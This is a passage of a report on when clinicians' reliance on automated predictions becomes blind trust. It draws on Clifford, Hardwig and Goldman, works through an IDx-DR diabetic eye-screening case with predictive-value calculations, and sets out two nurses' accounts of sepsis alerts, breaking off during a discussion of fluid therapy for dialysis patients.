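# Blind Trust in Automated Predictions: When Relying on a Machine Is a Failure of Epistemic Responsibility

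## Relying on others, and what makes trust blind

A person blindly trusts an automated prediction when no sign of error in the case at hand would make them stop relying on it. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to clinical medicine, where software now estimates which patients are developing an infection, which scans show a tumour and which people are likely to misuse a painkiller. Nurses and doctors can rarely check how the software reached these estimates. But most people can't check a pharmacist, a laboratory or a thermometer either, and they are usually right to rely on them. The question is when relying on a source one cannot check becomes a fault.

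### The duty to believe with care

The fault would be a failure of epistemic responsibility, the duty to form, keep and act on beliefs with the care that the situation and the stakes demand. Its best-known illustration is in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), where the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old, not very well built and often in need of repair. Others have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, which troubles him because an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, puts his trust in Providence and dismisses his suspicions of the builders as ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

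Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. Although the owner's belief was sincere, he had no right to it on the evidence he had, because he stifled his doubts when he should have looked into them. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made this voyage and many more. The owner would be "not one jot" less guilty, he says, because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief.

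This covers only people who are careless and lucky. The clinical cases also need a rule for people who took care and were still wrong, and it follows from the same premise. If the right to a belief depends on the evidence at the time, then a nurse who weighed all the evidence within her reach and still got it wrong has not failed in her duty, however badly the patient fared.

One might object that the owner was wrong to send the ship but not to believe her sound, since a man can feel certain and still order a survey. Clifford grants that he would still have a duty to investigate, but doubts that anyone who already holds a strong belief can investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. He also accepts that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief. Clinicians do this routinely. In this report, it is called reliance, which means acting on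 a source's output because one expects it to be correct, while leaving open whether it is correct in the case at hand.

A century later, the philosopher Lorraine Code built a general account of knowledge around the same duty, which she describes as an obligation to "know well" in *Epistemic Responsibility* (Code, 2020; first published in 1987). According to *The Epistemological and the Moral/Political in Epistemic Responsibility* (Koggel, 2016), Code's central claim is that the knower carries as much of the burden of credibility as the thing known. Koggel also stresses that Code's knowers learn and act in communities. The rival view, reliabilism, in its simplest form counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. *Responsibilism and the Analytic-Sociological Debate in Social Epistemology* (Dieleman, 2016) argues that reliabilists praise or blame people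 for whether they succeed in forming true beliefs, while Code does so for how they go about forming them.

The two views can disagree about reliance on machines. Suppose a doctor accepts every output of a very accurate system without looking at the patient. The doctor's beliefs come from a reliable process, so they count as justified under the simplest form of reliabilism. By Code's standard, the doctor has still not done the work of knowing well. The system's accuracy is usually enough for the patient, so the doctor's neglect goes unnoticed until the system makes a mistake.

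### Depending on experts one cannot check

Clifford allows a good deal of belief on authority, although the duty he describes, taken strictly, seems to forbid almost all belief. He calls it "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence", and says that a man too busy to study a question should have no time to believe. But in the second part of his essay, someone who knows no chemistry may take a chemist's word on how to make a substance, unless he knows something against the chemist's character or judgment. He should not take an old whaler's word that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole, because the whaler may be honest but had no means of finding out.

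Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, went further and argued that dependence of this sort is normal for a rational person. Suppose an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition p, and a layperson, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig holds that this makes B's belief in p rational, even if B has not investigated p, could not do so, and cannot assess or perhaps even understand A's evidence. He argues that it would be absurd to require B to have the evidence, because in any complex culture more is known than one person can master, and people's beliefs would then become less rational the more their culture knew.

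Hardwig also does not think the remedy is to think for oneself, since anyone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Scientists also rely on others. He cites a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig's expert is what this report calls an epistemic authority, a source in a much better position than oneself to get the truth on some subject. The layperson may raise objections with such an authority but must let the authority judge whether they are any good. One may, however, refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

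This picture only partly fits a clinician using an algorithm. She is not a layperson about her own patient, and it is disputed whether an authority's view should then replace hers or merely be added to it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for p, only evidence about A. Almassi argues that one can reject this claim and still agree that experts and everyone else depend on one another.

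Hardwig later described a layperson's trust as blind, and the epistemologist Alvin Goldman objected to the word. To Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, it suggests that the layperson has no rational justification at all. A novice may lack the expert's reasons and yet have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. Goldman considers the hard case, a novice faced with two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

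- the arguments the experts give, including whether one of them keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer back;
- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, among them degrees and licences;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Agreement is worth less than it looks. If Y simply repeats whatever X believes, Y's support adds nothing, however many Ys there are. Goldman states the condition with probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis in question. Y's agreement adds weight only if

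P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

In words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A doctor who sees the algorithm's prediction first and would have agreed with it whether or not it was right fails this test. The patient's chart then shows two opinions when there is only one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, produces this kind of agreement.

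As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published work on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies had paid for. But he thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. They are hard for a novice to check, but he answers that some expert claims become checkable by anyone over time. Only an astronomer can say today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether it happens.

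Predictive software suits this method rather well. It offers little argument for its predictions, but a hospital can record them and compare them with what happened. A good record still does not settle whether to trust the software. Clifford's shipowner knew that his ship had come home from every earlier voyage, but he had no answer to the particular signs that this time might be different.

Goldman gives an example of such a sign. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. You are entitled to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold is a defeater, information that removes or weakens one's justification for believing what a source says. Clifford allows for defeaters when he makes an exception for a chemist one knows something against, and Hardwig does so with his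 biased and dishonest experts. None of the three requires the listener to understand chemistry, physics or how the speaker's eyes work. Blindness therefore has to do with how the listener would respond to a defeater, and not simply with whether he understands the source. If failing to understand were enough, every patient who takes a prescription would be trusting blindly.

### Can one trust a machine?

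Hanhart and Zohar (2026), however, name three differences between a machine and Hardwig's experts in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. First, a radiologist who cannot say why a shadow looks malignant can still be questioned, argued with and held to account, whereas software cannot. Second, a radiologist's mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other, but a model repeats its mistakes across whole classes of patients in every hospital that uses it. Third, the evidence for a model's reliability comes from a population, while the doctor owes a decision to one patient.

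Differences like these underlie a dispute over whether "trust" is the right word. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that it is not. He imagines a burglar, Stan, who has watched Jane leave her house at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and who plans his break-in around her schedule. Stan relies on Jane, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Hatherley contrasts him with Brendan, who is chronically ill and takes a new pain to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Brendan does trust his doctor. On some theories the difference is goodwill, because Brendan counts on the doctor's caring about him. On others it is obligation, because the doctor ought to help and would deserve blame for not trying. Software has no goodwill and cannot bear blame, so Hatherley concludes that one can rely on it but not trust it. He still thinks that clinicians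 will have an epistemic obligation to defer to such systems if the systems come to outperform them.

Ferrario and colleagues replied with a less demanding definition, on which trusting a medical AI means relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring and control of it. A doctor who has used a system long enough to know how it performs and where it tends to go wrong stops revising those beliefs at each use. This definition doesn't require the machine to have motives. Hanhart and Zohar adopt it and warn that a course teaching clinicians to trust an output therefore teaches them to check it less. They would reserve trust for the developers, regulators and hospitals behind the system, who can break a commitment and answer for it. They would have clinicians rely on the output for a particular patient only to the extent that someone has validated that reliance.

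Hatherley seems right about what "trust" ordinarily means, at least between persons. But neither definition isolates what matters in the clinical cases. Here, "blind trust" means reliance that would continue unchanged whatever signs of error appeared in the case at hand. Because it is a kind of reliance, a person can have it towards a machine even if Hatherley is right. It is also narrower than relaxed checking. Two doctors might both sign off a normal result from an eye-screening program without a second look, though the first would stop if the patient mentioned blurred vision and the second would sign anyway. Both have relaxed their checking, and they behave identically when no sign of error appears, but only the second trusts the program blindly.

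The definition is hard to apply because it concerns what a person would have done, which a record of what they did may not reveal. Taken literally, it also applies to almost nobody, since even a very passive doctor would object if the software declared a corpse healthy. In practice, the signs that matter are those that someone in that position could be expected to notice, and the position can make a large difference. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of three hospital departments where radiologists used algorithmic tools. In one department, the radiologists could scroll through neighbouring slices of a chest scan and compare earlier images, and they worked at relating the machine's finding to their own. In the other two, they either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it without engaging with it.

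Dismissal of that kind can be as unresponsive to evidence as blind trust. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, a paper on medical AI, classifies the ways people can get trust in a machine wrong, including misplaced distrust, rather than defining such trust.

### What the person at the bedside adds

Clinicians can notice signs of error through both contextual and emotional judgement. Contextual judgement uses facts about the patient and situation that the algorithm does not receive. A nurse may know that a patient's pulse is racing because he has just climbed the stairs, while the software receives only the pulse reading. Emotional judgement relies on a feeling about the patient, such as worry, unease or compassion, which may or may not fit the facts. A single decision can involve both, as when a nurse feels uneasy before realising that the patient has stopped complaining.

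Hanhart and Zohar say feelings have a specific role in clinical reasoning. An ambiguous finding makes a doctor hesitate, and the hesitation prompts slower, more careful thought. A high confidence score from a machine can suppress that discomfort, even when the machine is handling an unfamiliar kind of case. Feelings can also mislead, as the shipowner's did. His early unhappiness about the ship fitted the evidence he had, but the light heart with which he watched her leave did not.

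### What a flag is worth

A clinician also needs to know how often a given output is right, and the usual figures are easy to misread. For example, a hypothetical program flags 90 per cent of people who have an infection (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 90 per cent of people who don't (its specificity). If 1,000 people come to a clinic with symptoms and 100 of them are infected, the program flags 90 of the infected. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are not infected, so only half of the 180 flagged people have the infection.

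That half is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 810 out of 820. Sensitivity and specificity start from people whose condition is already known. The predictive values start from the output, which is all the clinician has, and they change with how common the condition is, as Hanhart and Zohar point out for a negative eye screen. The same program gives very different results in three groups of 1,000:

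| Group of 1,000 | Infected | Flagged, infected | Flagged, not infected | Unflagged, infected | Unflagged, not infected | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 891 | 8% | 99.9% |
| Clinic patients with symptoms | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| Patients whom specialists already suspect | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |

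In the table, a flag multiplies the odds of infection by 9, which is the sensitivity (0.9) divided by the share of uninfected people wrongly flagged (0.1). Among the general public, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, so one in twelve flagged people is infected. Goldman uses the same ratio to weigh an expert's opinion, comparing how likely the expert would be to hold it if it were true with how likely if it were false.

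A low positive predictive value does not by itself justify ignoring the flags. A nurse who dismissed all 108 in the top row would be right 99 times but would turn away nine of the ten infected people. A negative result is also less safe in some settings than in others. In the bottom row, one unflagged patient in ten is infected. Studies often summarize a model by its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases above non-cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC alone is not enough to work out how many of the flagged patients on a particular ward are ill.

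The example also keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed across groups, but in real programs they may vary if errors cluster in certain kinds of patient. A patient's risk can also differ from that of the group he is screened with. Suppose a nurse screening the general public learns that a man's wife and children all caught the infection last week. For him, a flag is far more likely than one in twelve to be right, and a clear result is less reassuring than it would be for his neighbours. The program's output is the same either way because it doesn't use this information.

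## An eye-screening result that no doctor has checked

Hanhart and Zohar invented a case to test their view. A 58-year-old has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years and has no history of diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. A primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas and sends the pictures to IDx-DR, a program that reads them without a doctor. The result is negative, but the pictures only just passed the program's quality check. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, has to decide what to make of the result.

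In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first program in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose without a clinician reading the image. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the negative result reads "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". The patient may therefore still have mild retinopathy or another eye disease. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an online copy of the FDA's summary of its decision, includes a warning that the program does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk. A resident who concluded that the eyes were healthy would be inferring more than the result supports.

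### What the negative result is worth

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues compared the program with expert graders in a trial funded by the program's manufacturer (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Staff at ten American primary care practices, who had never photographed an eye, took the pictures for the program after four hours' training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and depth scans of the same eyes, and experts graded these without seeing the program's results. Of the 819 people with usable results from both the program and the experts, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, a category that includes swelling of the central retina. The program flagged 173 of them and missed 25. In the trial's statistical model, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity was 90.7 per cent.

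If p is the share of people screened who have the disease, then

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p].

At a prevalence of 10 per cent this is 0.8163 / (0.8163 + 0.0128), or about 98.5 per cent.

| Share with more than mild retinopathy | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value | Disease among people with a negative result |
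|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 51% | 1 in 65 |
| 19.4% | 96.7% | 69% | 1 in 30 |
| 30% | 94% | 80% | 1 in 18 |

The middle row comes from the trial. Partway through, the organisers began looking for people with high blood sugar so that they would find enough diseased eyes. Of the 319 people they recruited this way, 101 (32 per cent) had the disease, compared with 97 (19.4 per cent) of the other 500. A resident who knows the patient's blood sugar can therefore tell whether the risk of missed disease is nearer 1 in 30 or 1 in 16. This is a small piece of contextual judgement that the program can't make, because it takes in only photographs. Fifteen years of diabetes is a little above the trial's average of 12.7, which probably raises the risk slightly.

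Hanhart and Zohar object that this recruitment raised the prevalence of disease in the trial, so its figures do not apply to the resident's clinic. They do not mention that if a smaller share of the clinic's patients have the disease, a negative result is safer there than it was in the trial. A more serious worry is that the extra recruits may have had more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The researchers corrected specificity for the recruitment but not sensitivity. The researchers also give worst-case figures, which count all 40 people without an expert grading as errors by the program. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7 per cent and specificity to 89.8 per cent. At a prevalence of 19.4 per cent, about 1 negative result in 20 would be wrong.

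The program flagged everyone in the trial with severe retinopathy, including all 16 people whose eyes had begun to grow fragile new vessels. When the experts used the depth scans as well as the photographs, they found 51 people with disease that threatened their sight. Four of them were among the program's 581 negative results. So the resident may believe that the patient probably has no more than mild retinopathy, and very probably has nothing that threatens sight soon. If the result is wrong, the most likely harm is that a patient with moderate retinopathy waits up to a year for the next check.

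### What should change the resident's mind

The barely acceptable photograph is the only warning sign in the case. IDx-DR has a separate algorithm that checks focus, exposure, colour and field of view, and if three attempts fail, it recommends drops to widen the pupils. A picture that barely passes still counts as acceptable, but the published sensitivity is a single figure for all pictures that pass, so the resident cannot tell from it how the program performs on the worst of them. Cloudy lenses, a common cause of poor pictures, had no significant effect on sensitivity in the trial, although only about a tenth of the people analysed had lenses that were cloudy or that the experts could not grade.

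The resident can widen the pupils and take the photograph again, which would be useful because the picture would be better. The FDA's summary describes a test in which the program gave the same result 99.6 per cent of the time when different operators photographed the same 24 people with different cameras. Running it again on a similar picture would therefore provide almost no new evidence.

Some other facts would entirely remove the resident's justification for relying on the negative result. The trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so its figures do not apply to a patient who mentions one of these. They also do not apply to a patient who has already been diagnosed with severe retinopathy, or whose clinic used a camera other than the one the FDA specified. In all these cases the resident should send the patient to an eye specialist despite the negative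 result.

The resident can also look at the eye, though finding nothing wrong is weak evidence. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of the cases that this kind of expert grading identifies. Seeing extensive bleeding in the retina, however, would be a good reason to reject the result.

A resident who asks about symptoms, deals with the poor photograph and then accepts the result is not trusting the program blindly. If that patient turns out to be the one in 30, the resident was wrong but not epistemically irresponsible.

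### What a confidence score reports

IDx-DR gives the resident no confidence score, but many programs attach one to each result. At best, a score of 0.94 means that about 94 per cent of the cases with that score turn out as the program predicted. That can be true overall but badly misleading for one kind of case. Suppose 1,000 pictures receive a score of 0.94 for "no disease", and 940 of the eyes are clear. Among the 900 sharp pictures, 870 show clear eyes, but among the 100 blurred ones, only 70 do. A doctor who relied on the score for a blurred picture would put the risk of missed disease at 6 per cent, when it is 30 per cent.

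Hanhart and Zohar go further. They hold that a score shows only where a case ranks among those the program learned from, and that it cannot show when the program is being used outside the conditions in which its makers tested it. The first claim seems too strong for a score that someone has checked against outcomes. The second is right about the score, but a program can have other safeguards. IDx-DR's quality check detects one way a case can fall outside the tested conditions and can withhold the result, but it cannot detect that the patient has floaters.

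### Believing a program one cannot inspect

IDx-DR is easier to understand than many programs because it has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors look for, which are tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs. But the resident sees only the result and cannot trace how the program produced it.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that the accuracy of the verdicts should matter more than whether anyone can explain them. Doctors prescribe lithium to steady a patient's mood without knowing why it works, and much of their advice rests on associations they could not explain. Kerasidou and Kerasidou present and oppose this argument in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2025).

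In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a fuller defence. They first question what transparency could add. Suppose engineers build a second program, P, to show how an opaque program, A, reaches its results. A doctor reading P's charts still needs a reason to believe that they represent A correctly, and P is opaque too. Using a third program to explain P would raise the same problem.

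Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which adapts the reliabilism of the previous section to software: what justifies a doctor in believing a program's results is the program's reliability. Durán and Jongsma take the formal statement from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far).

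The inequality shows why reliability is worth having, but a doctor must still find out whether a given program is reliable or has only been right by luck. The theory offers four kinds of evidence: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result merely reflects the model's design, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

IDx-DR does fairly well by these standards. Its makers tested it in the clinics where they meant it to be used. This was worth doing because its sensitivity in the trial was ten points lower than the 97 per cent an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory set of images. Its detectors also follow established medical knowledge.

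The program's record in use is harder to assess. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) gives the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics, but that doesn't show how often the program was right. A specialist who sees a patient with a positive result will discover a false alarm, but a patient with a negative result goes home for a year, and nobody may ever connect a later diagnosis with the earlier miss. Ordinary use therefore tests positive results much better than negative ones like the resident's.

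Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Two groups of doctors believe the prediction and want to act safely, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The resident faces a milder version of this problem. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If this patient has missed the last three appointments, the resident might accept the result and still arrange a specialist's examination now.

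Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), replying in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept the distinction between belief and action but doubt that anyone can always keep the two apart in medicine. A program that seems only to diagnose may contain somebody's view of what a normal body is. One that recommends chemotherapy may include a judgment, hidden from both doctor and patient, about how much pain a longer life is worth. They also warn that people tend to overestimate the reliability of such systems, and suggest that transparency might offer some protection.

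Véliz and colleagues' strongest objection is that a reliable program can become unreliable. They imagine one that has correctly learned to predict serious cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep predicting them, and patients may have operations they do not need. This overtreatment is hard to spot, because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never learns that it would have stayed harmless. They think only randomised trials would reveal it.

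Some of these objections apply to IDx-DR more than others. The wording of its result shows its main value judgement, that mild disease can wait a year. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. But the trial tested a locked version of IDx-DR, which did not change with new data. A fixed program can still become less reliable if the patients or the way clinics take photographs change, so a doctor who cites the 2018 trial today needs some reason to think that neither has changed much.

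Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation is often insufficient for another reason, which is that a patient who shares in the decision may need to know why the program prefers one option. In Holm's example, a program recommends removing both of a woman's breasts. Knowing only that the program is accurate would give her little to help her decide. Holm allows that accuracy may be enough for some decisions. Following an instruction to come back in a year is plausibly one of them.

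Explanations may also help less than Holm hopes. A heat map highlights part of a scan but doesn't show what mattered there, so the doctor has to guess, and she is likely to guess whatever she would have looked for herself. Hanhart and Zohar cite a randomised study in which a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding image-based explanations did not reverse any of the loss.

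Kerasidou and Kerasidou, drawing on the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, object that a doctor has authority because she is trained in a scientific method that looks for causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations. They grant London that medicine has gaps in its causal knowledge, but reply that researchers try to close them, for instance with randomised trials. They add that accepting something merely because it works is a practical decision and gives no reason to think it true. They conclude that medical AI should remain a tool and not become an epistemic authority.

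This argument is stronger against programs that recommend treatments than against IDx-DR. A correlation can give the wrong answer about whether a drug will help, because that is a causal question. Whether a retina has bled is not, and a dependable sign of bleeding is good evidence even for someone who cannot explain it. For a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs, IDx-DR may well be an epistemic authority in this report's sense. Kerasidou and Kerasidou also require an authority to be able to help others see what counts as a good reason, which the program plainly cannot do. But a doctor can also rely on a tool that is not an authority, so their conclusion does not settle how far the resident may rely on IDx-DR.

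### Is a colleague any different?

Few people would call it blind trust if the resident had sent the photographs to a specialist and accepted the same one-line answer, even though the specialist might be unable to say exactly how she recognised a healthy retina. Hanhart and Zohar reply that a machine is different because nobody can question it or hold it to account, its errors affect whole groups, and the evidence for its reliability concerns a population.

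The claim about questioning is the easiest to test, because Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed doctors trying to question AI results. They spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for lung cancer and breast cancer and to estimate the maturity of children's bones. In each, the radiologist formed a judgement before opening the tool's result, which came without reasons and differed from the radiologist's judgement more often than not.

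Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final judgements. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they rechecked the scans as described earlier and changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density. One radiologist got three unexpected marks from the tool, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another delayed a case when the tool broke down, because it occasionally found something real that she had missed.

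The breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. They mostly glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them as false alarms. The bone radiologists had one X-ray and a textbook of standard images. When the tool put a child's bone age at nearly ten and the radiologist thought eight or nine, she went back over the same two pictures, learned nothing new and kept her own answer.

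Hanhart and Zohar attribute the difference to the richness of the images. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the tool's ability to settle doubts may also have mattered, and they leave the question to later research. They also lacked long-term outcomes to show which department's habits served patients best, so the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks.

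The lung radiologists got no answers from the machine and questioned its output by going back to the scan, much as one might check an absent colleague's report. A colleague who is present can also point to what she saw or change her mind. But a doctor with good images and enough time can recover part of what a conversation would provide. Hanhart and Zohar say that someone with an IDx-DR result and a photograph cannot check one against the other. That may be true of a family doctor, but it is less true of a resident who is learning to read retinas.

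The lung radiologists looked much less closely when the tool agreed with them. One said that if neither she nor the tool saw any nodules, "then okay, we're good!" By Goldman's test, this agreement was some evidence that the radiologists were right, because they had committed themselves before they saw the tool's result, as long as the tool did not tend to miss the same nodules they did. Hanhart and Zohar's warning that such agreement can produce certainty without any gain in knowledge therefore goes too far in their case. The resident saw IDx-DR's answer first, so agreeing with it afterwards is weaker evidence.

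Unlike a person, software cannot be held accountable for a mistake. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the program's results, an arrangement that Hanhart, Celi and colleagues call exceptional. That liability may compensate a patient who loses sight, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful, but it does not help the resident judge this photograph. Overruling the program also does not improve it, whereas a colleague who hears about her mistake may do better next time.

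The claim that a machine's errors fall on whole groups is partly right, but human errors cluster too. In the trial, the depth scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The expert graders, working from stereoscopic photographs, had found it in only six of them. The program flagged 16 of the 19 for referral, though it may have reacted to other damage in the same eyes.

The trial also found that the program gave more false alarms to people under 65, probably because younger retinas have a shiny membrane that it can mistake for fatty deposits. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant differences in sensitivity by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But they could have missed a large difference, because the 819 participants analysed included 198 people with the disease and only 12 Asian people.

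Unlike a specialist, the machine repeats the same error in every clinic that uses it. A patient who doubts one specialist can see another, who may well notice what the first missed, but a second clinic using IDx-DR will almost certainly give the same result. This consistency also has an advantage. Once researchers discover that a program fails on a certain group, they can warn every user, whereas nobody can issue such a warning about the cases a tired colleague will miss.

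The last claim, that the machine's credentials concern a population, is true of other sources too. Hanhart and Zohar argue that the resident cannot tell from the trial, the FDA's authorisation or the hospital's decision to buy the program whether to rely on this result. But a laboratory establishes the accuracy of a blood test on other people's blood, and a specialist earns her reputation on other patients. If such evidence gave no grounds for relying on a single result, doctors could hardly rely on any test. The resident can reasonably use the probability it provides until something about this patient makes that figure unsuitable. In the case as Hanhart and Zohar describe it, the only possible reason to think it unsuitable is the poor photograph, and widening the pupils for a better one takes about half an hour.

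## Two sepsis alerts: a nurse who refused and a nurse who complied

The resident with the eye-screening result could spend half an hour getting a better photograph, but a sepsis alert leaves less time. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Many American hospitals therefore run software that scans patients' records for signs of sepsis, and they link its alerts to a protocol, a fixed set of steps for staff to follow. Two nurses have described alerts that led to a step they thought was wrong; one refused and the other complied.

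### The nurses' accounts

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a sepsis flag appeared on the hospital's system while he was still listening to the ambulance report. The supervising charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Fluids are a routine first treatment because they help restore blood pressure.

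When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. This tube connects patients with kidney failure to a machine that cleans their blood. Her kidneys could not get rid of surplus fluid fast enough as urine, so Hart warned that the usual amount might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who had overheard the argument stepped in.

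Accounts differ on what the doctor ordered. Scientific American reports that it was dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A March 2025 Associated Press (AP) report, published in the Indianapolis Business Journal under the title *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. In the AP version, she got the protocol's treatment at a safer speed rather than a different treatment. Neither report gives her outcome or a final diagnosis. The hospital would not discuss the case but told Scientific American that it sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

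In June 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, told the Wall Street Journal about an alert that had flagged one of her patients for sepsis. According to the summary of the Journal's report in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. After 15 years with cancer patients, she said, "I know a septic patient when I see one" (PJ Media, 2023). But she understood the hospital's rules to require the protocol after any alert. She would need a doctor's approval to override it, and she believed she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and would add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

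UC Davis described the rules differently. It told the Journal that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that a nurse who feels strongly that a protocol makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. It said nurses do not face discipline for overriding a protocol unless doing so is "blatantly against standards of care".

Both stories rest on the nurses' own accounts, and people are more likely to tell reporters about alerts they were right to doubt. Beebe also represents the California Nurses Association at her hospital, and nurses' unions campaign for a right to override such software. Goldman would have a novice take this kind of interest into account, though it is no reason to disbelieve her.

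### A correct alert can lead to the wrong treatment

Durán and Jongsma's distinction between believing a prediction and acting on it matters here because someone at the hospital had decided in advance that patients should get fluids after an alert. A fact about the patient may be a reason to withhold fluids even if it gives no reason to doubt the prediction.

The dialysis catheter Hart discovered was a fact of this kind. It gives bacteria a route into the blood, so it should have made him think sepsis more likely. It also meant that a large volume of fluid was more dangerous for the woman. Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025), in *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, report that the main reasons dialysis patients are referred to intensive care are sepsis and fluid on the lungs. The alert could therefore have been correct about sepsis even if Hart was right about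 the danger of giving her fluid.

Beebe objected to the prediction itself. Leukaemia can change a patient's white blood cell count, which doctors also use as a sign of infection, so a program that doesn't allow for the disease may mistake it for sepsis. In this report's terms, the leukaemia was a defeater, a reason to doubt the alert. But it was only a partial one, because leukaemia and its treatment also weaken the body's defences, so people with the disease are more likely than most to develop sepsis.

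### Was Hart right about the fluids?

Scientific American treats Hart's refusal as having protected the patient's lungs. The research gives him some support, but less than the story suggests.

The 2021 international sepsis guideline recommended 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person. It had no separate rule for people on dialysis. The 2026 edition still suggests at least this amount, but *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* explains that the suggestion is now conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and that clinicians should adjust the volume to the patient.

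The most favourable evidence for Hart comes from Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*. They reanalysed CLOVERS, an American trial that randomly assigned 1,563 people with sepsis and low blood pressure either to receive more fluid first or to receive less fluid and earlier vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. The trial found no overall difference in deaths. But among the 89 participants on dialysis, 21 of the 45 in the liberal-fluid group died before going home, compared with 9 of the 44 in the restrictive group.

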